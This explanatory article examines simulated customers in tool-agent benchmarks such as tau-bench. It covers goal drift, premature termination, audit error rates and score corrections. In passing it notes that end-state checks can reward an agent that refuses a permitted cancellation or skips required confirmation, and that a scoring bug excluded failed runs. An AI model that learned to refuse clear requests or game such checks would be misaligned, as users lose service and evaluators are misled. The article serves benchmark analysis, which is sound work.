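# Goal drift and self-contradiction in simulated users of tool-agent benchmarks

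## How a language model plays a customer with a hidden task

Tool-agent benchmarks test AI agents on everyday jobs, such as rebooking a flight or returning a water bottle, which the agent does by calling software tools while it talks with a customer. Hiring people to play the customer for every run would be slow and expensive, so benchmark designers usually use a second language model, called the user simulator. Before the conversation starts, the user simulator receives a hidden task specification, which describes who the customer is, what they want and what they won't compromise on. The agent never sees this specification and has to learn what the customer wants by asking. At the end, a program checks what the agent did and marks it as a pass or a fail.

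This setup depends on the simulator following its assigned task. If it omits a condition or contradicts an earlier message, the agent can do exactly what the customer asked for and still fail.

The best-known benchmark of this type is *τ-bench* (tau, for tool-agent-user), which the customer-service AI company Sierra released in June 2024. It has two domains, a shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50 (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025). A successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps both and adds a telecom domain, where the simulated customer also operates a simulated phone.

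### Two models, one conversation

The agent works with a database, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy document. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. Under the policy, the agent must establish who the customer is before doing anything else, describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it, and refuse requests that the rules forbid. The tools enforce some rules, for instance by returning an error for a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, but the rest depend on the agent applying them correctly.

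In the retail and airline domains, the customer simulator has no tools and no access to the agent's tool calls. Its input is the specification, given as a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation), and the transcript so far. At each turn the benchmark adds the agent's latest message to the transcript and samples a new customer message from the model. Yao and colleagues used GPT-4 for this, and Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1.

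The specification is part of the model's input at every turn, so "forgetting" is a slightly misleading word for what a simulator does when the customer stops acting on a condition. The condition is still in the input, but the model's reply does not reflect it.

Barres and colleagues add the same page of rules to every task's script. The simulator must follow the scenario strictly, invent nothing, and treat anything the scenario leaves out as unknown. It must disclose information progressively, waiting until the agent asks for a piece of information before giving it. Giving it too early is a separate fault, called premature disclosure, which can leave the goal intact. The simulator should also write one message at a time and paraphrase its script instead of reciting it.

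These rules conflict slightly. A simulator that recited its whole script in the first message could hardly lose a condition later, but the test would no longer measure whether an agent can draw out what a customer wants. Under progressive disclosure, the simulator may leave a condition unmentioned for many turns and must then state it at the right moment.

The simulator also controls when the conversation ends, and anything the agent has not done by then stays undone. In τ-bench, the episode ends as soon as the simulator writes a stop marker, a fixed string that the program checks for. The τ²-bench prompt has three such markers: one for a satisfied goal, one for a transfer to another agent, and one for a conversation that has moved beyond what the script covers.

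### The end-state check and pass^k

The score comes from the end-state check, a program that compares the database at the end of the conversation with the expected database. Each τ-bench task has an annotated list of the correct write actions, meaning actions that change the database, and the expected database is the one those actions produce. In the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) version of the benchmark's newer banking domain, the program replays the required actions for most tasks and compares the result with the database the agent left.

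Yao and colleagues define the reward for an episode as a product of two parts, each either 0 or 1:

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The action part is 1 only if the final database matches the expected one. The output part is 1 only if the agent's messages contain certain required facts. In one retail task, the customer Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must make one return and no other change, and its messages must include the strings "54.04" and "41.64", regardless of how the conversation gets there.

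That makes the check fast and objective, but it leaves a good deal unchecked. Yao and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 is necessary for a good episode but may not be sufficient. For example, an agent could break the policy by issuing the return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass.

Concluding from a failed check that the agent failed also requires assuming that the script permits only one outcome and that the simulator follows the script. The designers wrote a draft instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript, reworded whatever was ambiguous and repeated the process. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and investigated all those with zero or low success. This is a good way to find unclear instructions, but it can't guarantee that a simulator will follow a clear one on the next run.

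A small error can make an episode fail. *SABER* (2025), a study of how strong models fail on τ-bench, fitted a regression to the models' action records and found that the deviations that predicted failure were those in state-changing steps. Each additional deviation of this kind cut the odds of success by 55 to 92% in the airline domain and by 87 to 96% in retail, depending on the model. A single unwanted cancellation is one such deviation, whether the agent made it by mistake or the simulated customer asked for it.

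Since both models sample their words, the same task plays out differently each time, and one success says little about reliability. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task. If an agent succeeds in c out of n runs, the estimate, averaged over tasks, is:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

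Take a task with 6 successes in 8 runs. Then pass^1 is 0.75, but pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. The older metric pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, would give a perfect 1 for k = 4. In the original experiments GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% in retail and a pass^8 of only about 25%. (If every task had the same 61% chance, eight straight successes would happen about 2% of the time, so the agent must have been dependable on some tasks and hopeless on others.)

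Pass^k is meant to measure how well an agent copes with harmless variation in the conversation. But it also falls when the variation breaks the task, and this effect grows with k. If a simulator ruins 5% of conversations at random, a flawless agent scores 95% on pass^1 and 66% on pass^8, and a reader of the leaderboard would conclude that the agent is unreliable.

### Ivan Hernandez and the air purifier

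One sample task from Barres and colleagues shows how goal drift arises. The customer is Ivan Hernandez of San Diego. He knows his user ID and postcode but can't remember his email address. He wants to know when order W4284542 will arrive. If it hasn't shipped, he wants the air purifier removed. If that can't be done, he wants the whole order cancelled and refunded to a gift card. If a gift-card refund is impossible, he doesn't want to cancel. He doesn't know which of these the shop allows. He is supposed to be polite, brief and firm.

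The correct ending for this task follows from the retail policy. An agent may change only the shipping address, payment method or item options (such as colour) of a pending order, so it can't remove the purifier by itself. The agent may cancel the whole order, but the refund then goes to the original payment method. Unless Ivan originally paid with a gift card, his last condition applies and he keeps the order. The expected database is then the same as at the start of the conversation.

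If Ivan did pay with a gift card, the right ending is a cancelled order. The script makes that ending less likely because it doesn't give him a reason to cancel. The policy accepts only two reasons, "no longer needed" or "ordered by mistake", and the order record can store the reason. The rest of this example assumes a pending order and a credit card.

The task can mislead the agent because the policy allows a refund to an existing gift card when a customer returns a *delivered* order. An agent that applies this rule to a cancellation will promise Ivan a refund to his gift card. If Ivan's simulator follows its instructions, it will accept, and the order will be wrongly cancelled. The check correctly records this as the agent's failure.

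The four conversations below were written for illustration and do not come from benchmark logs. All four begin the same way. Ivan asks about delivery, and the agent identifies him by name and postcode and sees that the order is pending. The agent then explains that it can't remove the purifier alone but could cancel the whole order.

In this constructed example, the simulator stays faithful to its hidden task. "Could the refund go on a gift card?" Ivan asks. The agent answers that it has to go back to his credit card. "Then I'd rather keep the order. Thanks for checking," he writes, and the simulator adds the stop marker. The order is still pending, as expected, so the run passes the check.

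In this constructed example, Ivan, the simulated customer, forgets the condition in his task. He writes, "OK, cancel the whole order then." The agent lists the order details, says the refund will go to the credit card in five to seven business days, and asks for a reason and confirmation. Ivan replies, "Yes, go ahead, I no longer need it." Neither of them has mentioned a gift card. The agent cancels the order, and the run fails the check because the order should still be pending.

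In this constructed example, the simulated user treats a firm condition as a mild preference. This time Ivan asks for a gift card and is told that it isn't possible. He replies, "Pity, that would have been handier. The credit card is fine, though. Please cancel, I no longer need any of it." The agent asks for confirmation, gets it and cancels, and the run fails the check.

In this constructed example, a simulated customer named Ivan contradicts his earlier refusal to cancel. He asks for the gift card, is told no, and writes, "In that case I don't want to cancel." The agent says it will leave the order alone and asks if he needs anything else. Ivan replies, "Only the cancellation, please, back to my credit card. I no longer need the order." The agent points out that he has just decided against this and asks whether he is sure. Ivan confirms, the agent cancels the order, and the check records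 a fail.

In all three failures, the agent told the truth about the refund, got an explicit yes and followed the policy. All three end with the same database state, as would a run in which the agent cancelled the order without permission. Someone has to compare the transcript with the specification to tell these cases apart.

An agent could still have passed by refusing to cancel, even though the customer was asking for the cancellation and the policy allows it. An agent trained on such scores would learn not to act on clear requests.

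The check can also wrongly pass an agent. Because the correct outcome here is no change, an agent that wrongly told Ivan that the shop never cancels anything would pass. An agent that fell into the gift-card trap would also pass if the simulated Ivan had lost interest in cancelling.

### What counts as drift

Goal drift occurs when the simulator forgets, reinterprets or abandons its specified goal or constraints. Reinterpretation is subtler because the condition still comes up in the conversation, but with a different force or meaning than in the specification. Self-contradiction occurs when the simulator says or chooses something that conflicts with what it said earlier in the same conversation.

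Drift is judged against the simulated user's private instructions and self-contradiction against the transcript, so a conversation can contain one without the other. The forgetful Ivan never contradicts himself, and a reader without his instructions would see a sensible customer and a competent agent. The Ivan who takes back his refusal both drifts and contradicts himself. A reader can catch a self-contradiction from the transcript alone, but may need the private instructions to notice drift.

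Many scripts require the customer to change course, so doing so is not necessarily drift. Ivan's instructions include every step of his retreat from the purifier to the whole order to nothing. In another sample task from Barres and colleagues, a traveller named Sophia Silva wants to book seats for herself and a companion for at most $500, and must drop the companion if, and only if, the price is higher. Dropping him at $480 would be drift, even though the message to the agent might be word for word the same as one that correctly follows the instructions at $520.

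Even with the script, it is sometimes hard to tell whether a simulated customer has drifted from its goal. In the opening example of the paper by Yao and colleagues, the customer wants to change a flight's destination or, failing that, have the agent cancel the flight and book a new one. The agent explains that it can't change the ticket and offers to cancel and rebook. "Oh… In that case just cancel it," the customer replies. Switching to a cancellation follows the script, but "just cancel it," taken literally, drops the rebooking. The example omits what comes next, so the customer may only be agreeing, in loose wording, to the first of the two steps.

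Badly written tasks are a bigger source of confusion, because they also make good agents fail. Princeton HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, warns on its benchmark page for the airline domain that 24 of the 50 original tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Its clean subset, built from the other 26, excludes tasks whose answer key has wrong passenger details or requires cancellations that the policy forbids, and tasks that were impossible because their dates had already passed. *SABER* also found that annotation errors and underspecified tasks lowered scores, and introduced a corrected version, τ-bench Verified.

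Imagining a simulator that obeys every line of its script helps distinguish drift from faults in the task. If a correct agent would still fail, the answer key is wrong or the task is impossible. If the simulator could answer a question in two ways and only one leads to a pass, the script is underspecified. Yao and colleagues give the example of a customer whose script states no payment method, so the simulator may name a different one on each run and produce a different database.

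As task repairs reduce the number of failures, a fixed number of conversations spoiled by the simulator accounts for a larger share of those that remain. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release in March 2026 included many community fixes for wrong expected actions and ambiguities, and reported scores of about 85% for text agents with reasoning. GPT-4o had initially scored roughly 61% in retail and 35% in airline.

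An agent is allowed to talk a customer into something if the specification leaves room for it. In the sample tasks, a telecom customer named John Smith has slow mobile data. He is willing to buy 2 GB of extra data if necessary, but he does not want to change his plan. If he is reluctant at first and the agent convinces him to buy the 2 GB, he has changed his mind within his stated limits, and the simulator has behaved correctly. If the agent convinces him to switch plans, the simulator has drifted. The agent may deserve some blame for pushing, but the simulator is responsible for following its instructions, however persuasive the agent is.

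### The lamp

Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their simulated customers had limitations. One of their examples is a user who accepts the agent's recommended lamp without checking its features.

The final database doesn't contain enough detail to show who is at fault for the lamp. If the specification asks for particular features and the customer never mentioned them, the agent had no way to choose correctly, and the simulator has lost part of its goal. If the customer did mention them and the agent still recommended the wrong lamp, the agent made the first mistake, and the simulator made a second by failing to object. If the specification lists no features, the task is underspecified, and the customer has nothing to check the recommendation against. In all three cases, the agent gets a zero if the lamp in the database doesn't match the answer key.

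## The τ²-bench audit: how often simulated customers make tasks impossible

For the June 2025 release of τ²-bench, Barres and colleagues had annotators compare 200 transcripts with the simulated customers' private scripts. GPT-4.1 had played both the customer and the agent. The annotators judged that the customer had made the task impossible in roughly one in eight airline and retail conversations and about one in seventeen telecom conversations.

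### What the annotators counted

Two annotators reviewed each conversation. They had the general rules for the simulator, the customer's private script, descriptions of any tools the customer could use, and the full record of messages and tool calls. For every customer turn, they checked whether the simulator had followed the general rules, followed the script, used its tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally and consistently. A self-contradiction would fall under the last check, but Barres and colleagues don't report self-contradictions separately.

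An error was critical if it made the task impossible to complete, for instance because the customer stated an intent that contradicted the goal or caused an irreversible change. All other errors were benign.

| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
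| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

Barres and colleagues write in the caption to their table that telecom had no critical errors, but the table lists three. The count of three is very likely right, since the main text gives the 6% figure twice and an appendix reproduces one of the three conversations.

It isn't entirely clear whether the table counts errors or conversations with errors. The annotators assessed individual turns, so one bad conversation could contribute two errors. Barres and colleagues treat the percentages as shares of conversations, as do the calculations below. Barres and colleagues also don't report how often the two annotators disagreed, which would be useful to know because it is a matter of judgement whether a very good agent could still have rescued a conversation.

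### Lost conditions and early exits

An appendix sorts the errors into four types:

| Type of error | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule about conversation structure | 19 | 11 | 0 |
| Ungrounded reference (an invented or misstated detail) | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing constraint | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Premature termination | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Only the missing constraints, which make up 11 of the 47 airline errors and 4 of the 20 retail errors, are clearly goal drift. The headline rates of 47% and 40% therefore greatly overstate how often the customer lost part of its goal. The most common errors are breaches of turn-taking or dialogue rules, and an agent can usually recover from them. The paper's example is a message that mixes a tool call with ordinary text, which is odd for retail, where the customer has no tools. Ungrounded references, such as a payment method not in the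 script, are also usually harmless.

Lost constraints are much more likely to make a task impossible. Barres and colleagues write that they caused most of the 13 critical airline errors, so at least seven of the 11 lost constraints made the task impossible. In retail, most critical errors were either lost constraints or premature terminations.

The appendix gives one critical failure from each domain. In the retail case, a customer wants to modify order W5061109. The shop allows only one such modification per order, so the agent asks the customer to confirm that the list of items is complete. The customer confirms, asks the agent to proceed, thanks it, and adds the stop marker to the same message, which ends the conversation before the agent can make the change.

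The airline customer has instructions to ask for a human agent if the outbound trip is unavailable. The agent reports that one of the original outbound flights no longer has economy seats, and offers to search for other economy flights for both the outbound and the new return trip. The customer should now ask for a human agent, but the simulator accepts the search, thanks the agent and ends the conversation.

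In the telecom case, the agent runs out of things to try and offers to transfer the customer to a human technician. The customer accepts and adds the marker for a completed transfer before the agent calls the transfer tool.

In all three cases, the simulator says yes and ends the conversation in the same message. Barres and colleagues label the airline case a missing constraint, but it is also a premature termination, so their count of two premature terminations in the airline domain may be too low.

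The benchmark's own rules make this kind of error damaging. The agent needs an explicit yes before it changes anything, so the customer's yes normally comes just before the action that decides the score. If the model playing the customer ends the conversation as soon as it agrees, the agent can't take that action. An agent that broke the rules by changing the order without asking would avoid this error.

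### How many failures belong to the simulator

These rates can be turned into a rough correction of the published scores. Let *p* be the measured pass rate and *c* the share of conversations with a critical error. If every critical error causes a failure, all the passes come from the remaining conversations, and the pass rate on those sound conversations is:

$$s = \frac{p}{1 - c}$$

GPT-4.1 scored 74% in retail. Dividing that by the 88% of conversations that were sound gives a success rate of about 84% on those conversations. The agent failed 26% of all runs, and simulator errors account for up to 12 of those 26 percentage points.

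| Domain | Measured pass^1 | Critical error rate | Pass^1 on sound conversations | Failure points | Of which simulator, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 74% | 12% | 84% | 26 | 12 |
| Airline | 56% | 13% | 64% | 44 | 13 |
| Telecom | 34% | 6% | 36% | 66 | 6 |

So the simulator could account for almost half of the measured failures in retail, about 30% in airline and 9% in telecom, where GPT-4.1 failed mainly for other reasons.

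The 12 points in retail are an upper limit on how much a flawless simulator would have raised the agent's score, because the agent would have failed some of the flawed conversations anyway. If it had failed them at the same 16% rate as the sound ones, it would still have lost about 2 of the 12 points, leaving a gain of about 10.

The effect of critical errors on pass^4 depends on whether they recur on the same tasks. If they occur independently in 12% of retail runs, an agent that never makes a mistake passes all four runs of a task with probability 0.88⁴, or about 60%. If they always occur on the same 12% of tasks, the agent always fails those tasks and passes the rest, so its pass^4 is 88%. The corresponding figures are 57% and 87% for airline, and 78% and 94% for telecom.

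The simulator's errors probably fall partly on the same tasks from run to run and partly at random. Barres and colleagues set the temperature of both models (the randomness in their choice of words) to 0, which makes repeated runs more alike, and scripts with awkward conditions are more likely to cause errors. Measuring how often errors recur on the same task would show how many of them benchmark designers could prevent by dropping or rewording tasks.

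### How far to trust the correction

The formula assumes that every critical error leads to a failed check. By definition it should, but a conversation with a critical error can still pass. In tasks like Ivan Hernandez's, where the order should stay unchanged, a customer who hangs up early leaves the database in the state the check requires.

The calculation also applies a rate from 50 or 100 annotated conversations to all the runs behind the published scores, four per task. GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer in each case, but Barres and colleagues don't explain how they chose the conversations for annotation.

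Reading 84% as the score that GPT-4.1 would get with a flawless simulator requires one more assumption, that the spoiled conversations were no harder than the rest. They may well have been harder. A script with five conditions gives the simulator more to lose and the agent more to get right. In that case, 84% is too high. (The later UserProxyBench measures the effect of goal deviation on pass rates directly.)

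The sample is also small. Six errors in 50 retail conversations are compatible with a true error rate of about 6% to 24%, using a standard 95% interval for small samples. The ranges are 8% to 21% for airline and 2% to 16% for telecom. The retail score on conversations without these errors would be about 79% if the true error rate were 6% and 97% if it were 24%, so the agent could have much room to improve or be nearly perfect.

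Scores from stronger agents provide a rough check on these rates. If the simulator spoils 12% of retail conversations, no agent that follows the rules should score much above 88%. By the same reasoning, the limits are about 87% in airline and 94% in telecom. UK AISI ran GPT-5 as the agent, with GPT-4.1 still playing the customer, and lists its results beside those on the public leaderboard. GPT-5 scored about 82% in retail in both, which leaves only about 6 points for the agent's own mistakes and any faulty tasks. In airline it scored 58% and 62%, so the simulator can't be the main reason for low scores there. In telecom it scored 94% and 96%. The higher score exceeds the estimated limit, which suggests that the true rate of critical errors in telecom is 4% or lower, at least in conversations with GPT-5.

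### Giving the customer a phone

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower error rates in telecom to how they built the domain. The customer's simulated phone comes with 15 tools for reading its state and 15 for changing it, so the simulator doesn't have to make up what the phone is doing.

In one of their sample conversations, John Smith's phone has had no service for several hours. The agent asks whether airplane mode is on. The simulator calls a tool, which returns that airplane mode is on and that the SIM card is invalid. The simulator tells the agent only about airplane mode. When the agent asks John to switch airplane mode off, the simulator calls another tool, and the status bar still shows no signal. The agent then asks about the SIM card and suggests reseating it. After the simulator does so, the status bar shows full signal.

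Under his script, John considers the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. The simulator can therefore use a tool to check whether he has what he wants, instead of judging whether the agent's promises amount to success. The simulator's prompt forbids making up tool results or using a tool before the agent has asked for the action. The final check also examines the phone, and the run passes if the service status is "connected".

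The telecom tasks are also less likely to have faulty scripts. A program assembles each task from small parts. Each part has a function that creates a fault, a function that repairs it and a test for the repaired state. The program then checks that the full set of repairs solves the task and that no smaller subset does. Barres and colleagues generated 2,285 tasks this way and selected 114 for the benchmark.

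The evidence that this makes the simulator more reliable is mixed. Total errors fell from 20 in 50 retail conversations to 8 in 50 telecom conversations, a drop too large to put down to luck. Critical errors fell from 6 to 3, but a gap that big would turn up about half the time even if the two domains had the same true rate.

The annotators found no missing constraints or ungrounded references in telecom, the errors that a readable phone should prevent. All eight telecom errors were premature terminations, which the phone does nothing to prevent. Retail had three premature terminations in the same number of conversations. In each telecom case, the simulator wrote the transfer marker before the agent had called the transfer tool. This is critical only when the task expects a transfer, which would explain why only three of the eight errors were critical.

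It's also hard to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of simpler goals. John Smith wants his phone to work, while Sophia Silva has a price limit, a companion, a seating preference and a single acceptable form of payment. A simulator playing John has far fewer details to track, whether or not it has a phone. Isolating the effect of the tools would require running the same telecom tasks with and without them, which Barres and colleagues did not do.

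They acknowledge that they have not yet investigated how to apply the method to the airline and retail domains. It isn't obvious how to do so, because a customer's preference for keeping an order over accepting a refund to a credit card can't be read from a device the way a phone's signal can.

According to Sierra's blog post on τ²-bench, *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios*, checks of the simulator revealed premature terminations and missing constraints, and the team patched the simulation logic in response. The post doesn't specify the patches, so the published rates may not describe later versions of the simulator.

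### Faults in the tasks and the code

Barres and colleagues distinguish simulator errors from task specification errors and from implementation errors, which are bugs in the benchmark's code. They tried to remove the other two kinds before assessing the simulator, because a simulated customer can't behave correctly if its script contradicts itself. They ran each task and reworded unclear instructions, much as Yao and colleagues had done. If the agent or the simulator made a passing mistake that would have ended the run early, a reviewer could correct it so that the team could see the rest of the task.

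This didn't catch everything. The τ³-bench release, which Barres dates to 18 March 2026 on a personal news page, included more than 75 further task fixes. Besides the wrong expected actions and ambiguous instructions, Barres and colleagues list two more kinds of fault in the project's README file: impossible constraints and missing fallback behaviours. They base this work on the analysis in *SABER*. In the release post, Barres and colleagues also credit an audit by Amazon, called τ²-Bench Verified, and changes that outside contributors submitted, including several from Anthropic. (The README places the fixes in airline, retail and banking, while the post refers to airline, retail and telecom.)

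None of these four kinds of fault involves a simulator disobeying a clear script. The closest is a missing fallback, where the script has no instruction for what the customer should do if the agent refuses a request. The simulator may then accept an alternative on one run and end the conversation on the next. This would look like goal drift to someone reading only the transcripts, but the simulator has not departed from any instruction.

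The fixes also change how to interpret the correction for retail. Subtracting the simulator's 12 points leaves 14 points of failure, but it would be wrong to attribute all of these to the agent, because some probably come from tasks that were still broken in 2025.

Some faulty tasks survived even the later revisions. In *J-tau*, a Japanese version of the benchmark, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) found another 18 invalid tasks among the 164 in airline and retail. One answer key required booking a flight of seven and a half hours for a customer who wanted three hours at most. Another included cancelled flights in the total cost of a customer's upcoming trips. Several others left out the payment method, a gap Yao and colleagues had also described.

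The audit compared scores on the six invalid airline tasks before and after repair. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% on the English originals and 78% on the repaired Japanese versions. Translation can't explain the rise, because the same model's score fell from 95% to 85% on the airline tasks that were only translated. Six tasks with three runs each is a small sample, but a 50-point rise is large.

Yano and colleagues also found a bug in the scoring code that favours the agent. The code treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure problems, retried them up to three times, and excluded the run from the average if they persisted. The small model Qwen3.5-4B ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with empty replies and still scored 93%. When Yano and colleagues counted these runs as failures, its score dropped to 29%, a larger change than any simulator error in the 2025 audit could have caused.

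### Later audits with newer simulators

Three teams have since checked the simulators in related benchmarks, using newer models. Two report very low error rates, but their figures measure different things.

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built the banking domain of τ³-bench and, in *τ-Knowledge*, checked its simulated customer using the method closest to that of the 2025 audit. GPT-5.2 with low reasoning effort plays the customer. They sampled two conversations, with different agents, for each of 97 tasks, and two annotators with customer-service expertise labeled every customer message. Only 4 of the 194 conversations (about 2%) contained a critical error. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 1% and 5%, and even 5% is lower than the 2025 rates for airline and retail.

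The newer model may not account for all of the improvement, because several things changed at once. Shi and colleagues also write their scripts differently. Each task has conditional rules that tie the customer's next move to something the agent has just done. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer reveals that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. These rules specify exactly when a condition applies, whereas Ivan's simulator has to recognise the moment itself.

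Weak agents may also make a simulator look better than it is, because an agent that goes wrong early may never reach the point where the simulated customer has to remember a late condition. This could be true of *τ-Knowledge*, where the best agent passed only about 26% of runs. Yano and colleagues found somewhat fewer simulator errors in conversations with a weak agent than with two strong ones, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Either way, a 2% critical error rate has little effect on the banking scores, because about three-quarters of runs fail.

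Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) report in *AppWorld-UL* that only 4 of 312 responses from the simulated user (1.3%) were incorrect. They read the responses themselves and judged whether a person with the same information would have answered similarly. Their benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, such as Amazon and Spotify, and the agent can message the user, played by GPT-5.5, when it needs something.

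This is a rate per response, and the rate per conversation would be quite different. Most of the reviewed tasks require only one or two questions to the user. If a customer with the same error rate had to write ten messages, about 12% of conversations would contain at least one wrong message. The critical error rate for retail in 2025 is also about 12%, but the two figures are not equivalent, because a wrong message doesn't always make the task impossible.

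Chen and colleagues also give their simulated user much less to do. It has a short list of questions and answers. When the agent asks a question, the model checks whether it matches one on the list. If it does, the model gives the listed answer in its own words, and if not, it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. The simulated user doesn't lead the conversation or decide when the task is finished, so it can't end the conversation too early, a common failure in telecom. But this also means the benchmark can't test how an agent handles a customer who raises new requests or hangs up in annoyance.

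Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulator matters by running the same agent with three models playing the user. The agent scored 39% with GPT-4.1, 45% with GPT-5 and 42% with GPT-5.5. They conclude that the simulator is stable. With 516 tasks, differences of this size could largely be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the older GPT-4.1 was a worse simulated user.

Yano and colleagues found much higher error rates. To choose a simulator for *J-tau*, they had GPT-5.6 Sol review conversations in which one of three open-weight models played a Japanese-speaking customer. Between 18% and 52% of conversations had a critical error, depending on the simulator and the agent. They adopted GLM-5.2, which had the lowest error rates, at 18% to 24%. Qwen3-235B had critical errors in 42% to 52% of conversations. Artificial Analysis uses Qwen3-235B as the simulated customer for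 its public leaderboard, but in English.

"Critical" must mean something weaker here than in the 2025 audit. With GLM-5.2 as both customer and agent, the review found critical errors in 24% of conversations, but in the main results for the same pair, the agent failed only 11% of airline runs, 18% of retail runs and 2% of telecom runs. Many conversations with a "critical" error must therefore have ended in a pass. Yano and colleagues define these errors as ones that affect the evaluation result, which could include a customer giving away information that helps the agent pass. The judging model may also be stricter than human annotators. In either case, the 24% figure can't meaningfully be used in the formula above.

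| Audit | Who played the user | Who judged | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barres and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Two annotators | Conversations with a critical error | 6% to 13% |
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.2, low reasoning | Two annotators | Conversations with a critical error | 2% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | The authors | Single responses that were incorrect | 1.3% |
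| Yano and colleagues | Three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Sol | Conversations with an error that affects the result | 18% to 52% |

### When the simulator changes the ranking

A second measurement by Yano and colleagues is easier to compare with the correction for τ²-bench. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read every failed run and judge whether the agent, the simulated customer or the evaluation itself had caused the failure. With GLM-5.2 as the agent, 63 of 342 retail runs failed, and the judge attributed 36 of those failures to the customer. That is 11% of all retail runs and more than half of the failures, close to the upper limits of 12% and just under half for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The judge attributed failures to the customer in only 5 of GLM-5.2's 150 airline runs and 2 of its 342 telecom runs.

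The number of failures the simulated customer caused also varied with the agent, even though the same model played the customer throughout. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the customer caused only 16 retail failures. So it isn't safe to measure a simulator's error rate with one agent and subtract it from another agent's score.

In most of the failures that the judge blamed on the customer, the customer had ended the conversation too early. The rules for ending a conversation appear only in the simulator's general guidelines, which Yano and colleagues had translated into Japanese. They suspected that the simulator followed these rules less faithfully in Japanese than in English, so they switched the guidelines back to English and told the simulator to converse in Japanese. They did not change the customers' scripts.

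With a better simulator, the simulated customer caused 57 failures in 1,710 retail runs across five agents, down from 125. Passes rose by 81, or nearly 5 percentage points. GLM-5.2 passed 26 more runs, but gpt-oss-120b passed one fewer because it caused more failures itself.

The change also reversed the order of the two strongest agents. In retail, Qwen3.5-397B led GLM-5.2 by 85% to 82% with the Japanese guidelines but trailed it by 87% to 89% with the English ones. These gaps are small enough that chance may have played a part, but removing the failures blamed on the customer from the original results also puts GLM-5.2 ahead, by 91% to 89%. Yano and colleagues nevertheless kept the Japanese guidelines in the released benchmark, because they wanted it to be fully localised, and they expect simulators to follow Japanese instructions better as models improve.

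## User Goal State Tracking: measuring which parts of a goal are lost

The τ²-bench annotators put every lost constraint in one category, whether the customer had dropped a price limit or forgotten to ask for a human agent. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a finer measure, User Goal State Tracking (UGST). It splits a simulated customer's goal into parts, and a language model checks after every turn which parts the simulator has kept. The paper also uses UGST to remind simulators of their goals and to train them.

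### Five kinds of failure

Mehri and colleagues first read about 50 conversations in which two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, played the customer. The goals came from τ-bench and from MultiWOZ, an older collection of travel and restaurant bookings. The failures fell into five kinds:

| Failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 33% | Told to return item A and exchange item B, the simulator asks to return both |
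| Contradiction | 23% | The customer doesn't have their credit card details, so the simulator makes some up |
| Wrongful termination | 21% | The simulator ends the conversation before the agent has replied |
| Poor length management | 12% | Told to book several flights, the simulator runs out of turns |
| Misprioritization | 11% | The simulator keeps pressing for something impossible and never gets to the rest |

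"Contradiction" here means a conflict with the script, so it counts as goal drift rather than self-contradiction. Poor length management results partly from the experiment, which stopped each conversation after ten turns per side.

The sample is 52 conversations in the paper's main text but 50 in the table caption. The larger number is probably right, because no whole number out of 50 makes 33%, while counts of 17, 12, 11, 6 and 6 add up to 52 and match the published shares almost exactly. If so, each conversation contributed exactly one failure, and the table shows how simulators fail but not how often. The shares are also rough, because 17 cases out of 52 are consistent with a true share of confusion from about 22% to 46%.

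### Why simulators drift

One common explanation is that the model follows the specification less closely as the conversation grows, because the specification stands at the start of the input and every new message adds text that competes with it. Mehri and colleagues cite *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), in which Li, Liu and colleagues had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations, compliance gradually fell over the rounds, and the model began to follow its partner's instruction.

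Li and colleagues suspected that the cause was attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when choosing the next one. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped each time the other speaker took a turn. They acknowledge that this shows only that attention and compliance decline together.

They then raised the share of attention on the prompt from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. Compliance improved, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell. This only partly tests whether a loss of attention caused the drift, because extra attention to an instruction could help even if the drift had another cause.

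In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether τ-bench customers played by three open-weight models move further from their goals with every turn, as they should if fading alone explained drift. At each turn, they compared the model's probabilities for the next words with those of GPT-4.1, which had the same goal and conversation. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. It stayed within a fairly narrow band from early turns to late ones.

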